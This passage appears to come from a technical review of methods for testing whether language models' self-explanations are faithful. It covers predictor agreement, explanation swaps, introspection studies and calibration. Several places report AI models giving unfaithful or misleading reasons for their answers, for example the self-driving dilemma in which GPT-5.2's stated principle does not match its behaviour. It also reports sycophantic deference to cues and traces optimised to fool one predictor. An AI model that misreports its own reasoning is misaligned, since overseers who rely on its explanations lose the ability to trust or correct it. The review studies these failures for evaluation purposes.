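W also doesn't measure whether scores are positive or negative, since predictors could agree perfectly on rank while one of them had a negative score for every model. The gains themselves are better evidence of this, and they were positive for 89 of the 90 combinations of predictor and reference model. The exception was GPT-5 mini, one of the two stronger predictors, reading the explanations of Qwen 3 0.6B, the weakest reference model. So, at least on average, a reversal like the one in the CHIVE tests did not occur on these datasets.

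A W of 0.75 is also compatible with a lot of disagreement about the better models. If all five predictors put the same six models at the bottom in the same order and ranked the other 12 at random, W would be about 0.76 on average. The real rankings are probably less random than that, but the better models' scores are close together. Nine of the 18 models have an NSG between 32.8% and 36.5%, each with a confidence interval four to five points wide. Mayne and colleagues note that most changes in rank between groups of predictors occur among models whose differences aren't significant. The agreement is therefore much stronger evidence that the smallest models explain themselves worst than that one leading model is better than another.

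Finally, predictors can agree because they make the same mistakes. If all five predict too many changes, they will make more errors on reference models that rarely change their answers, which leaves more for explanations to correct. The predictors would then agree on a ranking that partly reflects how often each model changes its answer, and this shared bias would make W high. Some biases differ between predictors. Gemma 3 27B appeared to favour Gemma models' explanations, while Gemini 3 Flash scored Gemini models relatively low. Averaging over several predictors reduces these biases but not the ones they all share.

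### Explanations that mislead all five predictors

Mayne and colleagues also use agreement between predictors to identify the worst explanations. They call an explanation *highly misleading* if all five predictors get the counterfactual wrong after reading it. The rate was 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B and 12.9% for Gemma 3 1B. For the largest models it was mostly between 6% and 8%, including 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.7% for GPT-5.2.

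For example, in one self-driving car dilemma, the car kills four men if it stays on course and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the two groups, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men. A careful reader of the explanation would have predicted that it would stay on course. Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

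Some cases in the count are less clear, because the definition has no baseline of predictions made without the explanation. All five predictors may already have been wrong before they read it. In that case the explanation failed to correct them, which is a lesser fault than misleading them. The name would better fit a count of cases in which most predictors were right without the explanation and all were wrong with it.

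The reference model's inconsistency can also produce such cases. If a model usually answers "yes" to a question and happens to answer "no" this time, five sensible predictors will all be wrong, however good the explanation. Mayne and colleagues calculated upper bounds on NSG for two models, which imply that a perfect predictor would be wrong about 6% of the time on Qwen3-32B and about 3% on Gemma 3 27B. The rates of highly misleading explanations for these models were 7.4% and 6.2%, so inconsistency could account for most of the cases for Qwen3-32B but less than half of those for Gemma 3 27B.

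Shared assumptions among the predictors are another possible cause. Mayne and colleagues calculated which feature changes make a highly misleading explanation more likely. In the breast cancer data, the risk was 1.83 times as high when the counterfactual changed whether the patient had received radiation therapy. In the income data, it was higher when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. They conclude that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to the task, and are not hiding social bias. But the radiation therapy result would also appear if all five predictors misjudged how the reference model treats that feature and the explanation didn't correct them.

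The definition of "highly misleading" also leaves out some harmful explanations, such as those that mislead both strong predictors but help a weak one. The trained explanations in the CHIVE tests had this effect on average. Adding predictors can lower the rate but not raise it, because one correct prediction removes an explanation from the count. The 6% to 15% rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on how often explanations mislead.

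### Training explanations to help a predictor

A predictor's weaknesses matter more once developers train models to score well with it. Hase and Potts do this in *counterfactual simulation training*. In its main form, the reference model answers a question that contains a planted cue. A predictor reads the reasoning trace and predicts what the model would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the reference model rewrites its trace to state that the cue influenced it, making up to ten attempts to get a correct prediction. Training then makes the successful traces more likely and the unsuccessful ones less likely.

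The predictor was Qwen3-235B in some experiments and DeepSeek V3 in others, both large open-weight models. Hase and Potts report an improvement of 35 points with planted cues, and of 31 to 48 points on the four datasets in their main experiment. On logic questions, the predictor detected 87% of cue-driven answers, up from 12%, with fewer than 3% false alarms. One trained model wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

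The improvement was only 2 points on general counterfactuals, which a language model wrote by, for example, reversing a question or asking it about something else.

The 2-point gain is in ordinary accuracy, while the 35-point gain is in a score that gives equal weight to detecting the cue's influence and avoiding false alarms. The equivalent gain in accuracy depends on how often the cue changes the answer. If it changed 35% of answers, as the training cues did for one model on exam questions, a rise in detection from 12% to 87% would add about 26 points of accuracy. If it changed 16%, the same rise would add about 12 points. The gain does therefore drop from planted cues to general questions, but by less than a direct comparison of the two figures suggests.

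Better explanations account for only some of the 2 points. Hase and Potts also measured the predictor's accuracy without the trace, which shows how the simulatability gain changed. The gain rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points on the logic questions and from 1.5 to 3 points on one set of ethics questions. On a second set of ethics questions and on legal questions, the predictor improved because the model's answers had become easier to predict without the trace.

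The skill the models learned was also narrow. Neither training with planted cues nor training on general counterfactuals improved results on the other. Training with planted cues did help with new cues of the same kind, but it helped little with cues that argue against an answer. In one experiment, the combined score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one.

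In the main experiments, the predictor that guided the training also scored the result. The method produced large gains with both Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V3, so it works with more than one predictor, but these gains don't show whether traces trained to help one predictor would also help the other.

There is some reason to doubt it, because the training keeps whatever wording leads its predictor to the right answer. If an uninformative rewrite had a one-in-ten chance of doing so and the attempts were independent, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 65% of the time. For general counterfactuals, Hase and Potts report a success rate of 70% to 80% after ten attempts. Some of those successes may be real improvements and others lucky wording. Scoring the rewritten traces with a predictor that had no part in selecting them would help distinguish the two.

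## Swapping in another model's explanation as a control

Another way to test whether a self-explanation carries information about the reference model, rather than just helping the predictor, is to replace it with another model's explanation of the same answer. If any sensible explanation would do, the replacement should raise the predictor's accuracy just as much. Mayne and colleagues ran this test on all five model families and found that self-explanations raised accuracy more in every family, but by a small margin. They interpret the difference as evidence of *privileged access*, meaning that a model can use information about itself that an outside observer of its inputs and outputs lacks.

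### How the swap works

With GPT-5.2 as the reference model, the test has four steps:

1. GPT-5.2 answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The evaluator looks for models from the other families that gave the same answer to the same question. If there are none, the question drops out.
3. The predictor sees the question, the answer and the counterfactual as before, but with one of those models' explanations in place of GPT-5.2's.
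4. The evaluator checks the prediction against GPT-5.2's own answer to the counterfactual, then averages over all eligible explanations and predictors.

The answers have to match because an explanation that argued for the opposite answer would mislead the predictor for that reason alone. The main comparison uses only the top three models of each family (Gemini 3 has two) so that the swapped explanations are high quality. It also excludes predictors related to the models involved.

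The *self-explanation uplift* is the difference between two NSGs:

uplift = NSG with own explanations − NSG with swapped explanations

Both NSGs use the same accuracy without explanation, so this equals:

uplift = (accuracy with own explanations − accuracy with swapped explanations) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

The last column of the table is the swapped NSG divided by the model's own NSG. The uplifts are as published and can differ by 0.1 from those calculated by subtracting the rounded scores.

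| Reference models | NSG, own explanations (%) | NSG, swapped explanations (%) | Uplift (points, 95% interval) | Share of NSG that survives the swap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) | 91 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) | 95 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) | 88 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) | 93 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) | 92 |

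No interval includes zero, so the uplift is unlikely to be due to chance. But it is small: a model's own explanations lead to only about 5 to 12 more correct predictions per 1,000 than another model's explanations do.

### Two readings of the gain that survives

About nine-tenths of the gain doesn't depend on which model wrote the explanation. This part may be generic help that any competent explanation could provide, such as cardiology facts or a correction of the predictor's false-change bias.

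The other reading is that the models make decisions in similar ways. They learned from similar texts, and the test keeps only questions on which they gave the same answer. If GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both rely on the type of chest pain, an Opus explanation that cites this factor is also true of GPT-5.2. The swap then replaces one faithful explanation with another, and the predictor does equally well with both. The gain that remains after the swap could therefore be entirely due to faithfulness.

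The uplift alone is not enough to choose between these readings, but cases where the two models answer the counterfactual differently can help. Mayne and colleagues describe one from the employment data. An employee aged 31 to 40 has a bachelor's degree, an entry-level sales job and a salary below $3,000 a month, and joined within the last two years. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predict that she will leave soon. GPT-5.2's explanation lists her short tenure as the strongest risk. Sonnet 4.5's explanation puts most weight on her salary and position being low for someone her age with a degree.

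In the counterfactual, she has a postgraduate degree and has been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicts she will stay, while Sonnet 4.5 still predicts she will leave. With GPT-5.2's explanation, all five predictors predicted she would stay, since her tenure had increased. With Sonnet's, all five predicted she would leave, since she was now even more overqualified. Each explanation led to the right prediction for the model that wrote it and the wrong one for the other model.

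### What the diverging cases can show

The predictor's instructions describe the reference model only as an analyst or a doctor, without naming it. Apart from random variation, the predictor therefore makes the same prediction from a given explanation, whichever model it is supposed to be predicting.

Suppose two models agree on 1,000 original questions and then diverge on 100 of the counterfactuals. On the other 900, both models gave the same answer, so each explanation is equally right or wrong for both. Averaged over the two models, swapping makes no difference there, even if every explanation is perfectly faithful. On the 100 diverging cases, a prediction that is right for one model is wrong for the other. If the models' own explanations lead to the right prediction 60% of the time, the swapped ones do so 40% of the time. The uplift in accuracy is 20% of 100 cases, or 2 points over the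 full 1,000. In general:

average uplift in accuracy = d × (2s − 1)

Here d is the share of counterfactuals on which the models diverge, and s is the predictor's accuracy on those cases when given the models' own explanations. The formula assumes the same predictors are used for both models.

Mayne and colleagues swapped explanations between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. At medium reasoning strength, the uplift was 4.9 points of NSG for Sonnet and 6.6 for GPT-5.2. Without explanations, predictors mispredicted these models about 27.5% of the time, so the average uplift is roughly 1.6 points of accuracy. The table shows the s required for different values of d.

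| Counterfactuals on which the two models diverge (d) | Accuracy on those cases with own explanations (s) |
|---|---|
| 2% | 90% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 10% | 58% |
| 20% | 54% |

If the models almost never answer differently, the small uplift mostly reflects their similarity, and their explanations describe the few differences well. If they answer differently on one counterfactual in five, the explanations hardly help a predictor tell the models apart, and the employment example is an exception.

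The published results do not include d, but the models' accuracies on the original tasks give some idea of it. On the employment questions, GPT-5.2 was right 60.0% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 36.8%, so they must have disagreed on at least 23% of them. The same calculation gives an average of at least 12% over the six tabular datasets. The models probably disagree less often after giving the same original answer, since two models that agree about one employee tend to agree about a similar one. Still, 2% looks low for d. If d is 5% or more, the explanations would point the right way in at most about two-thirds of the diverging cases.

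An evaluator who has the individual predictions could calculate s directly. Without an explanation, the predictor makes the same guess for both models, so its accuracy on the diverging cases averages exactly 50%, whether it is weak or strong. Cardiology lessons and a tendency to predict fewer changes also push the prediction the same way for both models, so they cannot raise s above 50%. A predictor that misses the relevant sentence can still lower s.

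The models will sometimes differ only because they answer inconsistently, which no explanation could help predict, and these cases pull s towards 50%. Asking both models each question many times and keeping only the stable differences would remove most of them.

Testing whether explanations are faithful where the models agree requires explanations that are plausible but false of both models, because cases where the models diverge cannot show this. To find features that neither model uses, an evaluator could change features and check that both models' answers stay the same. A third model could then justify the original answer with those unused features. If these explanations helped the predictor as much as the real ones, the gain from the real ones would be generic help.

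### What the swap leaves uncontrolled

Differences in explanation quality alone could not give all five families a positive uplift in a balanced exchange. If Claude's explanations are clearer or more specific than GPT-5's, they help the predictor with both models, which raises Claude's uplift and lowers GPT-5's by a similar amount. Quality can still affect comparisons between families, so GPT-5's larger uplift does not show that GPT-5 models have better self-knowledge than Gemma models. Differences in quality could also explain why models with a higher NSG tend to have a higher uplift.

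A weak model may have some knowledge of itself and still explain itself less usefully than a stronger model that is only explaining its own answer. When Mayne and colleagues repeated the test with all 18 models, including the smallest, Gemma's uplift fell from 1.7 points to 0.8. The only Gemma model this added was Gemma 3 1B, so if each model counts equally, its own explanations must have scored about 2 points lower than the swapped ones.

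The predictor may also use an explanation's tone, predicting that the model's answer will change easily if the explanation is hesitant and that it will not if the explanation is confident. This signal could be specific to the model that wrote the explanation, and could improve the predictions without giving any true reason for the answer. The shared format, in which every model writes an assessment and lists the most important factors, limits differences in layout but not in tone. To test for this effect, one model could rewrite all the explanations in the same style without adding or removing reasons.

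The choice of predictors could distort the uplift more than either of these. According to the study's text, predictors from the families of both the reference model and the explainer are excluded. The formulas exclude the reference model's family for self-explanations, but only the explainer's family for swapped ones. If the researchers followed the formulas, Gemma's self-explanations went to four predictors, two of them from the stronger group, while its swapped explanations went to weaker predictors on average. In the published figures, the stronger predictors are about 5.6 points more accurate with explanations than the weaker ones. The gap is an estimated 3 points when both groups predict the same 18 models, but even that could account for 1 to 1.5 points of Gemma's reported 1.7-point uplift. For GPT-5, the mismatch would hide some of the uplift. If the researchers followed the text instead,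 the distortion for Gemma would be much smaller. Using the same predictors for both kinds of explanation would avoid the problem.

The reported uplifts are also averages over predictors, so they don't show whether a weak predictor and a strong one would find the same uplift. A weak predictor that misses the difference between "short tenure" and "low salary for her education" will make the same prediction with either explanation, so its uplift will be zero. A strong predictor may detect the difference, but it may also disregard it and rely on its own judgement. Calculating the uplift separately for each predictor from the existing predictions could show which happens.

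Finally, a model that reasons before answering can copy its self-explanation from its reasoning trace, which takes no insight into its internal workings. Mayne and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that copying doesn't explain all of the uplift. Gemma 3 models don't produce reasoning traces and still had an uplift. When Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 swapped explanations with reasoning switched off, the uplift was 3.4 points for Sonnet and 8.9 for GPT-5.2 (with a wide interval of 4.5 to 13.2).

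The researchers randomized whether the answer or the explanation came first. For Gemma and the models with reasoning switched off, an explanation that came first served as written reasoning, and the answer may have followed from it. If the uplift remained when the answer came first, that would be better evidence that the model was drawing on something it had not already written down.

### Whether the uplift shows privileged access

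The other models in the swap had very little information about the reference model. Each explained its own answer, which happened to match, without having seen how the reference model answered other questions or being asked to explain it. The uplift therefore shows that self-explanations contain some information specific to the model that wrote them. Mayne and colleagues conclude that this information can't be derived from the model's input-output behaviour, but the uplift doesn't show that. An observer who had read a few hundred of GPT-5.2's employment predictions might have noticed that tenure mattered and written an equally useful explanation.

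*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter test, and the swap is modelled on it. One model learns to predict its own behaviour, and a second model learns to predict the first model's behaviour from the same number and mix of examples of that behaviour. If the first model still predicts itself better, it probably has information that the examples don't contain.

Each question was about a short, hypothetical output, such as the second character of the model's answer if it were asked to continue a list of animals. The model had to reply without reasoning in writing first. After training on 30,000 examples, Llama 3.1 70B (a Meta model) predicted its own behaviour on new tasks with 48.5% accuracy. GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, reached 31.8% when predicting Llama. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. More data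 did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. To predict the second character of its answer, a model would internally work out the answer and then read off the character. This fits another of their results. They changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a Claude model, and its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour (35.4% against 21.7%), although it had received no new training in self-prediction. The suggestion also fits the trained models' failures on long outputs, which are hard to simulate in one step. The models did no better than always guessing the most common outcome when asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character.

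*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects to reading this kind of advantage as introspection. One model may predict a given set of outputs better than another because their training data or built-in tendencies differ, without either one introspecting. Binder's team tested pairs in both directions, which rules out the simplest version of the objection, that one model is just better at predicting. But models may still be better at predicting outputs that resemble their own.

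Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found that models explain themselves better than other models explain them, and some evidence that similarity between the two models matters. In one experiment, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to exam questions and trained models to state whether removing it would change Qwen3-8B's answer, and to what. Training raised the share of cases in which Qwen was completely right about itself from 8.9% to 83.4%, while the trained Llama-3.1-8B was right about Qwen 58.1% of the time. Self-simulation could account for much of Qwen's advantage over Llama, since Qwen can find its answer without the hint by answering the question, whereas Llama has to guess what Qwen would have chosen.

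Another experiment trained models to describe what activates particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B. The explaining model received the feature itself as input, so this tested whether it could interpret another model's internal state. On features not seen in training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100, its close relative Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. On whole internal states rather than single features, both Llama models scored about 49 and Qwen3-8B scored 21. Models with similar internals share the advantage, so it isn't strictly self-knowledge.

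The main negative result comes from *Would this change your answer?*, which tests how edits to real conversations change a model's behaviour. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on 23,944 examples to predict how such edits affect their own behaviour, and on the same number to predict how the edits affect the other model's. On about 1,400 to 1,500 new claims for each target, neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it.

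| Study | What the model had to predict | Result about itself | Result for another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of Llama 70B's short output | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether a hint or follow-up question would sway Llama 70B | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B's answer without a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) |
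| Li and colleagues | The effect of altering Qwen3-8B's internal state | 64.0% | 54.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| *Would this change your answer?* | Whether editing a conversation would change the behaviour of Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B | No advantage | Matched the self-trained model |

The paper offers two possible reasons why its results disagree with those of Li and colleagues, who used the same pair of models. Privileged access may be fragile, or it may appear only after a model has learned the target's general habits, which takes more data when the questions are more varied. The kind of prediction may also matter. The clearest advantages are on questions about the exact content of an answer, which a model can find by producing the answer internally. Whether a user's opinion or a reworded prompt will sway a model is easier to guess from general knowledge of how language models behave. Claude Opus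 4.8, which had no training on either target, did about as well as the trained models or slightly better, so there was little sign of information that only the target could supply.

Some of the negative evidence concerns neither small models nor edited prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, cites a study by Song and colleagues in which models had to predict sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted other models' temperatures.

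### Self-prediction, explanation and faithfulness

These studies bear only indirectly on the swap test, because predicting one's own behavior is a different task from writing an explanation that helps another model predict it. A model can predict itself correctly without being able to say why, but an explanation has to state the reasons in words that another model can apply to a case the explaining model has not seen. A model may also give a good account of its reasons but make mistakes when it applies that account to predict itself.

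The two lines of research also differ in training. Before training, the models in Binder and colleagues' study predicted their own behavior about as well as a rule that always picks the most common outcome. The models in the swap test had no special training in explaining themselves. If their uplift came from introspection, they had an ability without training that the models in the other study showed only after it. The ability may have emerged more recently, or the tasks may differ enough to explain the gap, but the self-prediction results don't directly support the introspection interpretation.

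Training a model to explain itself can also change the model that the explanations are about. Li and colleagues keep the original model as the target and train a copy to explain it, which they acknowledge isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense. *Would this change your answer?* reports a preliminary attempt to avoid the problem by penalizing changes in Qwen3-8B's ordinary behaviour during training. The model's behaviour stayed almost the same, but its predictions about itself did not improve.

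An explanation can be faithful without privileged access. A model's explanation may correctly state that the user's opinion swayed its answer, based only on the general fact that language models often defer to users. An outsider could have written the same explanation. If GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 had both relied on the employee's tenure and both explanations had cited it, the explanations would have been faithful and the uplift would have been zero. Privileged access also doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since a model could have accurate information about what it will do and still give false reasons for it. A low uplift is therefore weak evidence against an explanation, and a high uplift shows that the explanation is informative about the model that wrote it, but not that every reason in it is true.

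## Calibrating the predictor and choosing the baseline

The swap test compares two explanations without establishing whether either is true. An evaluator can also test the predictor itself by giving it explanations already known to be true or false. If the predictor predicts no better with a true explanation, or follows a false one just as readily, its score for a real self-explanation is weak evidence of whether that explanation is faithful.

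### Explanations known to be true

Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) ran this check in *ALMANACS*, a benchmark for explanation methods. Their yes-or-no questions cover 12 topics, such as hiring decisions and sycophancy. Each question comes from a template with five blanks, each with 15 possible phrases. Some phrases appear only in the test questions, so a predictor can't do well just by interpolating between familiar cases.

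None of the questions has an objectively correct answer, which limits how much an explanation can help by teaching the predictor about the subject.

The predictor is GPT-4. It sees ten similar questions with the reference model's answers and estimates the probability that the model will say "yes" to a new question. In the explanation condition, each of the ten examples comes with an explanation, but the new question never does, so no explanation can leak its answer. The score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the estimate is from the model's real probability:

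KL = average of y log(y / p) + (1 − y) log((1 − y) / (1 − p))

Here y is the model's probability of answering "yes" and p is the predictor's estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0. With natural logarithms, an estimate of 60% scores 0.23 if the real probability is 90%.

To test GPT-4 as a predictor, Mills and colleagues replaced the reference model with a formula. It gives each phrase a number, multiplies the five numbers by fixed weights, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. This let them write explanations that were certain to be true. A vague explanation described how much each blank mattered, which phrases had the highest and lowest values, and whether the blank favoured "yes" or "no". An exact one listed the weights and the numbers for every phrase in the training questions.

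| Prediction method | KL divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, examples only | 0.54 |
| GPT-4, examples and vague true explanation | 0.30 |
| GPT-4, examples and exact true explanation | 0.16 |
| Always predicting the average training answer | 0.41 |
| Logistic regression on the training answers | 0.35 |

GPT-4 passed the test, since both true explanations improved its predictions and the more detailed one improved them more. But without an explanation, GPT-4 did worse than a rule that always predicts the average, so more than half of the improvement from the vague explanation (0.13 of 0.24) only brought it level with that rule.

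The benchmark's two real reference models were small open models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Without explanations, GPT-4's average KL divergence was 0.10 for the smaller model and 0.08 for the larger. With the models' own written explanations, it was 0.10 for both. Most of the increase for the larger model came from one topic, situational awareness, where the divergence rose from 0.12 to 0.27. The three other explanation methods, including lists of the most influential words, did not reliably improve GPT-4's predictions either.

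These explanations may have contained little useful information, or GPT-4 may have been unable to detect a small benefit. The check with the formula doesn't settle which, because GPT-4 had far more room to improve in that check (0.54) than on the real models (0.10 or less). The true explanations also stated a general rule, while the models' own explanations discussed individual cases in prose.

A closer calibration would use explanations that resemble the real ones but whose faithfulness is known. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, when they extended the precision measure to news summaries and medical advice. They gave the model its own explanation as it responded to the counterfactual, so that its behaviour would follow the explanation. Precision was 1.00, as it should be. Chen and colleagues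 had earlier tested the opposite case, using explanations for answers the model had not chosen, and precision fell by about half.

Both checks use extremes, but real self-explanations are probably partly true. An evaluator could instruct a model to follow a written rule, confirm that it does, and prepare three explanations of the same length and style: one that states the rule correctly, one that gets one factor wrong, and one that gets every factor wrong. A suitable predictor should score them in that order. No study described here has calibrated a predictor this way.

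### Comparing the predictor with people

Several studies check a language-model predictor against people. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The comparison between people also matters, because people don't always agree.

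| Study and material | What people judged | Kappa between people | Kappa between people and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, factual questions | Which answer the explanation implies, if any | 0.504 | 0.486 (GPT-4), 0.339 (GPT-3) |
| Chen and colleagues, choosing the better of two replies | The same | 0.265 | 0.296 (GPT-4), 0.058 (GPT-3) |
| Limpijankit and colleagues, news summaries | Whether each point of the explanation appears in a text | 0.54 | 0.61 (GPT-4 Turbo) |
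| Limpijankit and colleagues, medical advice | The same | 0.74 | 0.65 (GPT-4 Turbo) |

Chen and colleagues recruited crowd workers who had answered at least 9 of 11 qualifying questions correctly, and three of them judged each counterfactual. GPT-4 agreed with these workers about as well as they agreed with each other. On the second dataset, however, the workers' agreement was only 0.265, so matching it is an undemanding test. The researchers kept human judges for the factual questions but replaced them with GPT-4 on the second dataset, where human judgements were the least consistent standard for checking the model.

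Limpijankit and colleagues used three students for each task. Agreement between pairs of students on the news summaries ranged from 0.35 to 0.71, so GPT-4 Turbo's small advantage there may mean little. The students checked whether certain points appeared in a text. This is closer to reading comprehension than to predicting behaviour, and a model that is good at one can be poor at the other.

Mills and colleagues compared people's results with GPT-4's, rather than comparing their individual judgements. Ten people worked 40 hours each on 1,848 prompts built from 375 questions, with the same ten examples as GPT-4. Overall, no explanation method clearly helped either the people or GPT-4. The researchers consider these results consistent, but two imprecise experiments can both miss a real effect. On hiring decisions, the models' own explanations and the lists of influential words helped people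 but not GPT-4.

GPT-4 also predicted the models' answers better than people did on almost every topic. Mills and colleagues conclude that, compared with a human study, their benchmark is more likely to miss a helpful explanation than to credit a useless one.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* found that explanations improved language models' predictions much more than people's. In the human study, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to changed questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. In the tests with language models, explanations raised the weaker predictor's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15.

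Much of this difference may come from the rules. The volunteers had to guess every time, even if they had no idea. The language models could decline to guess, and the study counted that as an error. One of the weaker predictor's results shows the effect:

| Condition | Share of questions it guessed on (%) | Accuracy when guessing (%) | Accuracy on all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 56.6 | 84.3 | 47.6 |
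| With explanation | 91.4 | 88.2 | 80.7 |

Explanations raised the predictor's score by 33.1 points, but its accuracy when it guessed rose by only 3.9. If the predictor had tossed a coin whenever it declined to guess, it would have been right 69.3% of the time without explanations and 85.0% with them, a gain of 15.7 points, which is less than half the reported figure. An evaluator should therefore require a guess in both conditions or report how often the predictor declined.

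On the questions both answered, the volunteers and the language model gave the same prediction 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. If both said "yes" half the time, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so the kappa would be about 0.2. This agreement is weak support for using the model in place of people.

The volunteers also wrote down their reasons, which can show how an explanation misled them. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer inferred that GPT-4 would judge police officers' work dangerous and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. An evaluator can read such reasons to see whether a predictor used the explanation, although a language model's stated reasons may be unfaithful too.

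Agreement with people matters most if people will read the explanations. It matters less if the aim is to find out whether the explanations are true, because people are limited predictors too.

### The limit set by the reference model's randomness

Even a well-calibrated predictor can't reach perfect accuracy if the reference model gives different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated NSG ceilings for two models as the scores of an imaginary *oracle* that always predicts each model's most common answer.

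The table converts these ceilings into accuracies. Its last column divides the measured NSG by the ceiling.

| Reference model | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | Oracle accuracy (%) | Measured NSG (%) | NSG ceiling (%) | Share of ceiling reached (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 93.6 | 35.6 | 77.8 | 46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 97.4 | 34.9 | 91.0 | 38 |

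The two models have almost the same NSG, but Qwen3-32B answers less consistently, so its explanations achieved a larger share of the NSG that was possible for it. Ranking models by NSG alone penalizes them for inconsistent answers as well as poor explanations.

Estimating the ceiling takes many samples. Suppose a model is evenly divided between two answers and the evaluator samples it five times. At least three of the samples must match, and on average the more common answer makes up 69% of them, well above the true ceiling of 50%. To avoid this overestimate, the evaluator can find the most common answer in one half of the samples and score it on the other half.

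Repeated samples of the original question are also useful. If the reference model answers "no" about the first heart patient in six of ten samples, an explanation of a "yes" may be true of that answer but still mislead a predictor about what the model usually does.

Mayne and colleagues argue that a perfectly faithful explanation would mention such uncertainty, but they never saw a model do this. Scoring predictions as right or wrong gives little credit for this information, because the predictor must still choose one answer even when the explanation shows that a case is close. A score based on probabilities, such as the KL divergence, would reward it.

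### What the predictor sees without the explanation

The gain also depends on how much the baseline reveals about the reference model. When Mayne and colleagues left only the counterfactual in the baseline for the Qwen 3 family, every model still had a significant gain, but Qwen 3 0.6B moved from the lowest gain in the family to the highest.

The gain over this smaller baseline has two parts:

gain over the counterfactual alone = gain from seeing the original question and answer + further gain from the explanation

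Seeing the original question and answer probably helps predictors a lot with Qwen 3 0.6B, since the model nearly always gives the same answer. Its behaviour also differs from the predictors' own judgement, so it is hard to predict with no information about the model. In the main test, predictors were right 65.7% of the time after seeing one answer and 69.5% after also seeing the explanation. Suppose they were right 45% of the time with only the counterfactual (an invented figure). Of the 24.5-point gain over that baseline, 20.7 points would then come from the original question and answer and only 3.8 from the explanation.

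With the smaller baseline, the explanation therefore gets credit for information that the answer already gives. The usual baseline has a similar weakness, because the explanation still gets credit for anything a second or third answer would have revealed.

| Baseline information | What a gain measures | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual only | Value of the original answer and explanation together | Additional test by Mayne and colleagues |
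| Counterfactual and one original answer | What the explanation adds to a single observed answer | Main test by Mayne and colleagues |
| New question and ten answers to similar questions | What explanations add to a short record of behaviour | Mills and colleagues |

The longer record may partly explain why Mills and colleagues found no benefit from self-explanations while Mayne and colleagues found one. The studies also differ in their models, questions and scoring.

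An evaluator can also fit a simple statistical model to the reference model's answers. Mills and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 500 questions for each template. The average KL divergence was 0.11 for the smaller reference model and 0.09 for the larger. The regressions did about as well as GPT-4 with ten examples and explanations, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen templates that were hard for logistic regression. An evaluator with a few hundred logged answers per template could therefore have predicted these models about as well without reading an explanation.

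A baseline with more examples can hide the value of a faithful explanation. If a model follows a simple rule and says so, ten examples may reveal the same rule, and the explanation gets no credit. The baseline should match the number of examples the reader will have. A company monitoring a deployed model has thousands of its answers, while a patient reading one diagnosis has only that one. Measuring the gain with one, ten and a hundred examples would cover both situations and show how quickly more examples make the explanation redundant.

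### Measures that need no predictor

Another way to check a predictor is to compare its results with a measure that doesn't use one. The *correlational counterfactual test* changes the input, usually by inserting a word, and records how far the reference model's answer shifts. It then checks whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Faithful explanations should mention words that had a large effect more often than words that had little or none.

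*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* introduces the phi-CCT, a simpler version of the CCT that doesn't need the model's answer probabilities. It uses the phi coefficient to measure the correlation between whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentions the word.

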